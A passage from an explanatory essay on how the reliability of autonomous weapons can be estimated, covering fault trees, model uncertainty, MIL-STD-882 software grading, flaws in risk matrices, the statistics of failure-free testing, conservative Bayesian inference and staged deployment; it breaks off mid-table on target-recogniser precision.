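Defenders of these assessments answer that they were always more useful for showing which failures contribute most to the risk than for calculating the total. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had preoccupied regulators. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance, followed by a small leak through a stuck valve. Lewis's group also thought well of the method and wanted regulators to use it more.

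This defence seems right. If every probability in a tree is ten times too low, the total is badly wrong but the order of the scenarios stays the same. The drone's fault tree would show jamming under two safeguards, and whether or not an engineer believes the 1 in 2,000 figure, she could conclude that navigation without satellites is a better investment than a fourth safeguard. But analysts may still rank the worse scenario last if they allow for shared causes in one scenario and overlook them in another.

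### The chance that the calculation is wrong

An analyst who reports a probability is really reporting what the probability would be if the analysis were correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed including the chance that it isn't, which this reference calls model uncertainty. If X is the accident, then

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

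The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, and a careful reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and again says 1 in 1,000. The reader's own probability should then be

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

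This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term of the sum. If the catastrophe did happen, the report would most likely have contained a mistake.

Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields to check whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is too pessimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff make mistakes in 1 to 2 percent of drug doses. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Many of those were rounding or copying errors that need not have changed a conclusion, so none of these rates applies directly to a risk assessment. Still, a reader would need a good reason to put an argument's chance of a serious flaw below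 1 in 1,000.

A calculated probability can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in the arithmetic. In 1954 weapon designers at Los Alamos, excellent physicists who knew that the stakes were high, expected the Castle Bravo test bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an arithmetical error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

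Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven in New York State would do so by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. The analysts had in fact made a mistake by relying on the Earth's survival so far, since nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for another feared disaster, a black hole at CERN's larger collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives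 that remark as an example of a figure much smaller than the chance that it is mistaken.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake can make a moderate probability too high as easily as too low. But a figure of one in a billion leaves far more room for the true probability to be higher than lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right raises one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

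The numbers are less extreme for a weapon, but the formula still matters. Suppose a contractor calculates one unintended engagement per million. Reviewers see a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in the calculation, in which case they would expect one per 1,000. Their combined estimate is about 1 in 20,000. If the contractor fits better components and calculates 1 in 10 million, the combined estimate barely changes. If an independent team checks the analysis and halves the chance of a flaw, the combined estimate improves to about 1 in 38,000. Ord and colleagues recommend such checks, separate arguments that would not all fail for the same reason, and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

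Reviewers still have to estimate the formula's inputs. Another group might see a 1 percent chance of a flaw and expect one unintended engagement per 10,000 if the flaw exists. From the same contractor's report, they would arrive at 1 in 500,000, which is 25 times lower. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of the accident given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate. A reviewer who based that estimate on the record of comparable weapons would face the reference class problem again.

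### How the US military grades software

A fault tree for an autonomous weapon also needs a failure probability for the software. Daniels and Tudor, who work on safety-critical software, doubt that software has one in the way a pump does, because it doesn't corrode or wear out. They imagine a program with a counter that runs out of room, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Other specialists reply that a program's faults are fixed but nobody knows when it will receive an input that triggers one, so the failures look random to its users. Both sides have a point, and together their arguments imply that a program's failure rate depends on how it is used. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 after software reused from Ariane 4 encountered conditions that the older rocket had not produced.

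The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, supports the doubters' view. The Department of Defense introduced the current edition, E, in *System Safety* (2012) and amended it in 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendment mainly added the protection of civilians. She lists no changes to the section on software. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that an edition F might follow. The Air Force test centre's rules of May 2026 still refer to edition E.

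For hardware, the standard combines a category of severity with a level of probability, and prefers measured rates where they are available. For software, it calls a failure probability "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers instead grade how much control the software has and how bad the resulting accident could be. The two grades give an index from 1 to 5, which determines how thoroughly they must examine the program. For accidents that could kill someone, the scheme works like this:

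| What the software controls | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| It acts on its own, with no planned way to step in safely | 1 | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety tests |
| It acts on its own, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Someone or something else must complete its commands, and there are backups | 2 | The same without the code analysis |
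| It only informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety tests |
| It has no bearing on safety | 5 | None |

The Harpy's targeting software would presumably belong in the top row. A drone that waits for a person to approve each target might qualify for the third row if it had the necessary backups.

An index of 1 means that an error would have serious consequences and that little would prevent them. It doesn't mean that an error is likely, and the Department of Defense states that this grid is not an assessment of risk. Two programs can pass the same examination and have very different failure rates. The scheme is a sensible way to decide where to focus effort, because it uses facts that engineers can establish from the design. It may suit machine learning less well, since analysing a neural network's code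 reveals little about what the network will do.

### Why coloured grids put risks in the wrong order

The standard's hardware scheme is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or a label, such as "high" or "medium". In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved that such grids can put risks in the wrong order, however carefully people fill them in. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the argument.

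Cox measures a risk by multiplying its probability by its damage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. All hazards with the same risk *n* then lie on the curve

probability × damage = n

On a risk matrix, a curve joining hazards of equal risk slopes downward, because a hazard that does more damage must be less probable to carry the same risk. The borders between cells, however, are all vertical or horizontal. Suppose that a red cell, for the worst risks, shares an edge with a green cell, for the mildest. The equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge passes through both cells, so hazards above the curve in the green cell are riskier than hazards below it in the red cell.

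A designer can prevent this by putting yellow cells between red and green. Cox added two more requirements: a small increase in risk should never turn a green hazard red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three grid meets all three requirements. The cells with the lowest probability or the lowest damage are green, the cell with the highest of both is red, and the other three are yellow. Even this grid can rank two hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with probability 0.32 and damage 0.98 has a risk of 0.31 and is green, while one with 0.35 for both has a risk of 0.12 and is yellow.

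The errors are worst when the more damaging accidents are also the rarer ones, which is common and probably true of many weapons. Suppose a two-by-two grid divides the probability and damage scales at 0.5, and rates a hazard "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose also that probability and damage add up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list. A hazard with 0.4 and 0.35 is then "low", with a risk (probability times damage) of 0.14, and a hazard with 0.7 and 0.05 is "medium", with a risk of 0.035. Every "medium" hazard on this list is less risky than every "low" one, so an official would rank them more accurately at random than by using the grid.

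These problems also occur in practice. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of risk matrices in the oil and gas industry, found that most of the papers it examined contained matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, where some red cells represented less risk than yellow ones.

Cox's proof assumes that people want to rank risks by multiplying probability by damage, a method Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. The Air Force test centre accepts that its own matrix is not proportional, and describes this as an aversion to hazards. That is a legitimate choice, but a reader can't tell from a cell's colour that it was made.

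### Risk schemes for military AI

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, offers the most developed scheme of this kind for autonomous weapons. The scheme uses a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Assessors examine the hazard, which includes the weapon's payload, range and ability to learn, and any protective measures, such as a remote off switch or a limit on flying time. They also consider who and what is within the weapon's reach, and how easily they could be harmed. These factors can add up, reinforce one another or set off chain reactions. Assessors also account for outside conditions, such as political pressure to deploy a weapon before anyone has tested it properly.

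As a checklist, the framework is broader than a fault tree, and it would lead an assessor to consider people who can't leave a battlefield because of poverty or disability. But it has no rule for turning the factors into a probability. The assessor judges the probability and then uses a five-by-five matrix to look up a rating of negligible, low, high or extreme.

The matrix is only an illustration, and Blanchard and colleagues call it an initial framework and cite Cox's criticism. Its lowest of five likelihood bands runs from 0 to 0.20, so it treats a 1 in 5 chance of disaster the same as a 1 in 5 million chance. It rates "serious" harm in that band as negligible. The paper doesn't define its levels of severity, but if "major" harm meant a thousand deaths and "light" harm meant one, the matrix would rate a 15 percent chance of a thousand deaths, or 150 expected deaths, as a low risk and a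 65 percent chance of one death as a high risk. In one example, the paper also gives the same bands as percentages, which would make them a hundred times smaller.

The scale also doesn't specify whether a likelihood of 0.20 is per attack, per year or per war. The Air Force test centre's rules state more directly than most writing about autonomous weapons that the probability of a hazard is meaningless without a specific period of exposure.

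Blanchard and colleagues recognize that assessors will disagree about likelihoods, so they grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak. A low likelihood with weak evidence can then count the same as a higher one with strong evidence. This rough allowance for model uncertainty is better than none, but the size of the shift, one band on the grid, is set by convention. The correct adjustment was a factor of a thousand in Ord and colleagues' example and about 50 in the contractor's case.

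To decide how much risk is acceptable, Blanchard and colleagues turn to the Weight Formula of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

*I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. *C* is the importance of what the weapon achieves, such as national security. *Wx* and *Wy* are the weights that a community generally gives to the principle and to the competing interest. A high result favours protecting the principle.

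Suppose that two governments agree on every fact about a weapon and that *I* and *C* are both 4. One gives civilian protection twice the weight of security and gets 2, so it would restrict the weapon. The other reverses the weights and gets 0.5, so it would probably allow it. Blanchard and colleagues decline to fill in the numbers because people might see them as arbitrary, and they want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian groups to settle the thresholds. They admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the community that such a forum would represent. The output is therefore a record of how a group balanced its interests, which could be very useful in a negotiation, but it doesn't predict how often the weapon will go wrong.

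Panwar, of the United Services Institution of India, has proposed another scheme in a chapter of Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024). The scheme covers military systems with AI in general, and the chapter's title describes it as a "qualitative risk evaluation model". A qualitative grade can help officials decide which systems need the closest scrutiny, but they can't use it to estimate how many unintended engagements to expect. In the book's introduction, Schraagen expects armed forces to add AI to existing systems more often than to field it alone. A grade for the AI component would then leave out failures in how the new software and the old equipment work together.

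### Why no fixed formula works

Part of the problem is that engineers lack good data for some of the inputs. They may not know what share of failures safeguards have in common, or how often a seeker mistakes a civilian ship's radar for a military one. These quantities have true values, and engineers could estimate them better with enough data. Until then, the calculated probability is only as reliable as the estimates used to produce it, and those can vary widely. NASA's managers and engineers gave failure rates for the Space Shuttle that differed by a factor of a thousand.

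More data on the listed parts won't reveal a scenario that nobody has listed. The fighter pilots who lost their computers at the international date line presumably met an event missing from any fault tree because nobody had imagined it, rather than one given the wrong probability. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes how to build models that let an autonomous machine track its own dangers while it operates, and notes that such a model often labels only some of the possible situations as safe or dangerous. The unlabelled part may be small for a warehouse robot, but a weapon's enemies will deliberately look for situations its model leaves unlabelled.

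Other numbers in these schemes express value judgments rather than estimates. MIL-STD-882 puts a death and a loss of $10 million in the same category, "catastrophic", and a thousand deaths would belong there too. No experiment could show that this is correct or incorrect, because the Department of Defense decided to treat these outcomes alike. The weights in Alexy's formula are also value judgments. When a formula includes such judgments, its result looks like a measurement, and people who object to the judgments may seem to be disputing the facts.

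Publishing the value judgements separately would at least let people debate them openly, and independent checks can correct some of the inputs. These steps don't address scenarios that the analysis left out, but testing the complete weapon can reveal shared flaws or interactions that nobody thought to include.

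## How much failure-free testing can prove

Testers can run the complete weapon many times and count its mistakes, without building a fault tree or guessing which safeguards share a weakness. But a mistake the weapon makes once in 10,000 engagements will probably not appear even in a few thousand trials.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose that a weapon has the same probability *p* of an unintended engagement in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. With a *p* of 1 in 10,000, a thousand trials all go well about 90 percent of the time, so a clean result is hardly evidence of anything better. To find a bound, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would have been a surprise, by convention one with a chance of only 5 percent:

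(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 100. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 clean trials, which support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at that level.

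Here, "95 percent confidence" means that a weapon with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the weapon is this safe, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before testing, which statisticians call the prior.

A failure during the test makes the claim more expensive without ruling it out:

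| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

If one trial in 30,000 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will accept, because extending the test after every failure gives a bad weapon extra chances to pass. They will also reject some good weapons. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

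The table also assumes that nobody changes the weapon after a failure. In practice, engineers will want to repair it, and the repaired weapon is not the one tested in the earlier trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see a long run without failures after the repair as the only way to gain confidence in it.

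The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real use, somebody notices every failure, and the trials are independent. Suppose testers collect their 30,000 attacks in 300 sorties of 100 attacks each, and the attacks on a sortie all succeed or all fail depending on the weather and terrain. They then have only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The bound for real trials would fall somewhere in between. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can make a significant difference.

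### Waiting a million years for one failure

The best-known demonstration of these limits came from two NASA engineers. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see it fail once:

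| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is not enough evidence to distinguish this computer from one that is ten times worse. To tell them apart, Butler and Finelli would wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies. The strict requirement is understandable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a rate of one in a billion per hour leaves about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

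One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from debugging with reliability growth models, which project how a program will improve as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six bugs. They extended the trend to the required level and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For five other programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

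Debugging yields diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

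Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Testing cannot establish that a particular set of versions is an exception. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would imply, a hundred-year test would probably reveal none. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable systems but can never confirm it in extremely reliable ones.

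They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 16 months instead of a million years. An autonomous weapon doesn't fit this exception, even though it attacks only occasionally, because its seeker examines signals or images continuously while it searches, and any of them could set off a mistaken attack. Someone also has to determine whether the weapon responded correctly to each test, which can take much longer than the test itself.

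### What a clean record predicts

A commander about to use a weapon may care less about an upper bound than about the chance of getting through the next campaign without an accident. Littlewood and Strigini derived that chance for an observer who starts with no knowledge at all. They represented ignorance by giving every possible failure rate equal weight. Clean operation for a time *t₀* then reduces the weight of high rates more than that of low ones, and averaging over what remains gives

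chance of a further time *t* without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If *t* equals *t₀*, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. It has a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000. The same formula works for engagements. After 1,000 failure-free trials, the fleet of 200 drones that makes 10,000 attacks a year has only a 9 percent chance of getting through its first year without an unintended engagement. After 30,000 failure-free trials, it has a 75 percent chance.

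Few engineers are that ignorant about their own product, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic". Their general formula allows for previous knowledge:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Here *a* and *b* describe the prior, roughly as if the observer had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. Suppose that after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the observer gives the system an even chance of lasting a million hours. Different values of *a* and *b* can lead to this conclusion. With one pair, the observer gave the system a 46 percent chance before the test, and the test raised that to 50 percent, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior. Other pairs require an even more favorable starting belief.

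A strong prior therefore needs its own evidence, and a manufacturer's good record provides only a limited amount. If we again start from ignorance, and a contractor has delivered *n* products that all met their requirements, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 86 percent. This could be a useful reason to choose that contractor, but it leaves a 1 in 7 chance that the product falls short, and the estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

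In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They were disappointed that, after twenty years, nobody was collecting data on how well good engineering practice works, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

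### The worst prior an assessor could defend

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a single statement that engineers might be able to defend, such as being 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Most engineers could not defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The method uses the least favorable result from all the priors that agree with the statement.

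In an example from Bishop and Bloomfield's group, the worst prior before any testing gives a 1 percent chance that the system fails every time and a 99 percent chance that it fails exactly once in 2,000 uses. The chance of failure at the next use is then

(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 1/2,000) ≈ 1/95

The small doubt affects the figure far more than the claim does, much as in Ord and colleagues' calculation about flawed arguments. But 50 clean trials bring the figure down to about 1 in 1,750. They rule out a system that always fails, and the worst remaining possibility is one that fails about once in 50 uses, which is often enough to matter but still leaves it a fair chance of passing. More clean trials can never bring the figure below 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has not defended a lower failure rate. To go lower, the assessor would have to defend something more, such as a chance that the software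 has no faults at all. That might be reasonable for a simple program that cuts off a drone's engine at a boundary, but I doubt that anyone could defend it for a machine-learned image recogniser.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived a version that gives confidence in a bound. The assessor believes, with confidence *θ*, that the developers have met an ambitious goal *ε*, and wants to show that the failure rate is below a less demanding bound *p*. After *n* clean trials, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief is

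θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior places all the doubt just above *p*, where an unacceptable weapon is hardest to catch. For a weapon with a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a required bound of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives:

| Confidence before testing that the weapon meets its goal | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 8,300 |
| 50 percent | 32,700 |
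| 10 percent | 57,100 |

The 3/n rule gives 30,000 trials regardless of the assessor's prior. An assessor with a strong prior needs far fewer, and one with a weak prior needs nearly twice as many. The manufacturer and a sceptical neighbour could therefore accept the same method and test results, yet differ by a factor of seven on how much testing is enough. The method narrows their dispute to one number, which each side has to justify.

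Salako and Muhammad stress that the most conservative prior for one question is not the most conservative for another. An assessor who finds the most conservative prior for the next engagement and reuses it to calculate the chance of a year without failures may get an answer that is too optimistic, because another defensible prior could give a lower chance.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

Researchers have applied these methods most thoroughly to self-driving cars, where human drivers provide a natural standard. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to American road deaths. Human drivers had a fatal accident about once in 92 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was as safe. By 2020 Waymo had driven a little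 over 20 million miles on public roads.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference, for a developer whose goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. For a stricter bound of one fatal accident in about 240 million miles, the more confident assessor would need roughly 190 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs. Under the least favorable assumptions consistent with the assessor's belief, a car that met the goal would be so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so a death is strong evidence that the car did not meet it.

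Their treatment of software updates matters more for weapons, at least those whose software changes often. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the claim. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 percent certain, it needs 19 million clean miles of its own, and if 80 percent certain, 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor's confidence that the developers had met their goal applied only to the old version.

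Carmakers have largely resisted proving safety by mileage and prefer to test selected dangerous scenarios, such as a child running into the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop, or a way to calculate the risk that remains. Knowing how often the car fails in each scenario is only half of what an assessor needs. The overall failure rate is

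θ = (θ₁ × w₁) + (θ₂ × w₂) + …

where each *θᵢ* is the failure rate in one type of scenario and each *wᵢ* is that type's share of real driving. The shares make up the operational profile, the mix of situations a system meets in real use.

Scenario tests can be better or worse than ordinary driving at finding a fault, depending on how common the fault's scenario is in real driving. Suppose testers divide 1,000 tests equally among ten types of scenario, and a fault appears in only one type. That type gets 100 tests. If it makes up 1 percent of real driving, it would come up only about 10 times in 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving. If it makes up half of real driving, it would come up about 500 times.

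Records that omit how a system failed can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one, and some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, when it can start to matter a great deal. In the paper's example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs some 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type calculates a figure about a thousand times smaller, although both assume the worst prior they can.

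The assessor with the less detailed log reaches the more favorable conclusion because a detailed log gives a sceptic more to argue from. If the log records that the monitor missed a danger, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never do so, and treat the failure as strong evidence of a bad monitor. The sceptic can't make that argument if the log doesn't record the type of failure. The factor of a thousand depends on how rare Salako and Muhammad allow each type of failure to be, so it should not be applied to other systems. But their remedy, which is to repeat the calculation for every combination of types that could have occurred and keep the worst result, is general. The same problem would arise for a radar-hunting munition if its log listed "mission failed" both when it ignored an enemy radar and when it dived on a civilian one.

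Salako and Muhammad also examined the case where the assessor is not sure that the monitor's decisions are independent. As the record without failures grows, the worst-case confidence first rises, then eventually falls toward zero, because a very long run without failures starts to look like the result of a long stretch of easy conditions.

### Widening use in stages

When testing before deployment is inconclusive, careful early use can supply more evidence. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, and the other 10 percent have one every 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces about a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk falls to about 1 in 7 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident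 by then. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments before operation were badly wrong.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), by the same three researchers, proposes introducing a new system gradually. Its owners limit early use to keep the risk acceptable, and each period of safe operation justifies more use.

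The stages can grow because a clean record limits the risk of the next stage. Suppose that reviewers are 90 percent confident that a weapon practically never makes an unintended engagement, but have no idea how often it would make one if they are wrong. After any number of clean engagements, the chance of at least one failure in the same number again is at most 2.6 percent, even under the worst assumption about the failure rate. A weapon that fails often would very likely have failed already, and one that rarely fails will probably get through the next stage too. So 100 clean engagements can justify 100 more, the resulting 200 can justify another 200, and so on. If the reviewers are only 50 percent confident, the limit is 17 percent per stage. The first stage is riskier because there is no record yet, and its risk is up to 10 percent for reviewers who are 90 percent confident.

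An army may not be able to keep to such a schedule. Going from 400 engagements in a quiet year to a million in a large war would take more than eleven doublings, and a government under attack will not wait for them. New software may also mean returning the weapon to an early stage.

Supporters of early deployment also count on repairs. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would accept some uncertainty about a car's safety if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated how much repairs can help. If the owners stop using the whole fleet after each dangerous failure until engineers have attempted a repair, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's life is at most

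(number of dangerous faults × chance that a failure causes an accident) / chance that a repair succeeds

In Bishop's aircraft example, the software has one dangerous fault, pilots and backup systems prevent an accident in all but 1 in 1,000 failures, and each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of leading engineers to find and fix the fault. The expected number of accidents is 0.01, regardless of how often the software fails. An autonomous weapon that nobody can call back has no pilot to step in. If every such failure leads to an unintended engagement, the same formula gives an expected ten unintended engagements before the fault is fixed. Bishop also acknowledges that early users may bear more of the risk. With a weapon, those at risk would include people who never agreed to its use.

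### Is modest reliability enough?

Nobody has shown that a weapon needs to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, even though simple designs protect better against the system's own faults. A weapon that attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements could be an improvement if the soldiers it replaces do so once in 100. On this view, proofs that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion are irrelevant to weapons.

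Testing can support moderate reliability claims. The designers of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant originally required that its protection software fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted that figure based on the software's development and analysis, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence.

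A similar claim seems feasible for a drone that can practise without firing. Ten drones that each make 20 mock attacks a day would complete 3,000 in 15 days, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if none failed. They would need five months to support 1 in 10,000 and 41 years to support 1 in a million. A munition that is destroyed when used is harder to test. If each one costs $100,000, 300 launches would cost $30 million and 30,000 would cost $3 billion. Testers could carry the seeker on an aircraft instead, but they would learn little about the final dive.

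Even so, a bound of 1 in 1,000 allows ten unintended engagements in the fleet that makes 10,000 attacks a year, and a thousand in a war with a million attacks. To show that the weapon is an improvement, a government would also need to know the error rate of the soldiers or weapons it would otherwise use.

The bound also doesn't account for how many people each mistake would kill. In the invented list for a radar-hunting munition, the most common mistake was attacking a civilian weather radar, which happened once in 1,000 missions. A test of 3,000 representative missions would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The munition attacked a passenger ship only once in 100,000 missions, but those attacks accounted for more than half of the expected deaths. Testers would need 300,000 missions to have the same chance of exposing that mistake.

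Testers could save effort by deliberately exposing the munition to a passenger ship's radar. If one mission in ten encounters such a ship, a mistake rate below 1 in 100,000 missions corresponds to fewer than 1 mistake in 10,000 encounters. Testers could demonstrate that with 30,000 encounters without a mistake. But for this calculation they would need to know how many missions will encounter a ship, and no test of the munition can determine that.

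## Why test results may not carry over to combat

Testers can only guess many facts about a future war, including how many ships a munition will encounter. Those guesses affect even the simplest estimate of a weapon's accuracy, which is how many of the objects it selects for attack are really targets.

### Scoring a target recogniser

A target recogniser is software that analyses images or signals and flags the objects it classifies as targets. Testers usually report its recall, the share of real targets it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other objects it wrongly flags. People who live near the battlefield have more reason to care about its precision, the share of flagged objects that are real targets. If nobody checks the flagged objects, each error can lead to an unintended engagement.

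Suppose a recogniser finds 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 of the vehicles, plus 1 percent of the other 990 objects, which is 9.9. About half its alarms are wrong, even though it classifies 99 percent of the objects correctly. In general,

precision = (s × d) / [(s × d) + (1 − s) × f]

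where *s* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Changing only the number of targets gives:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1 percent |
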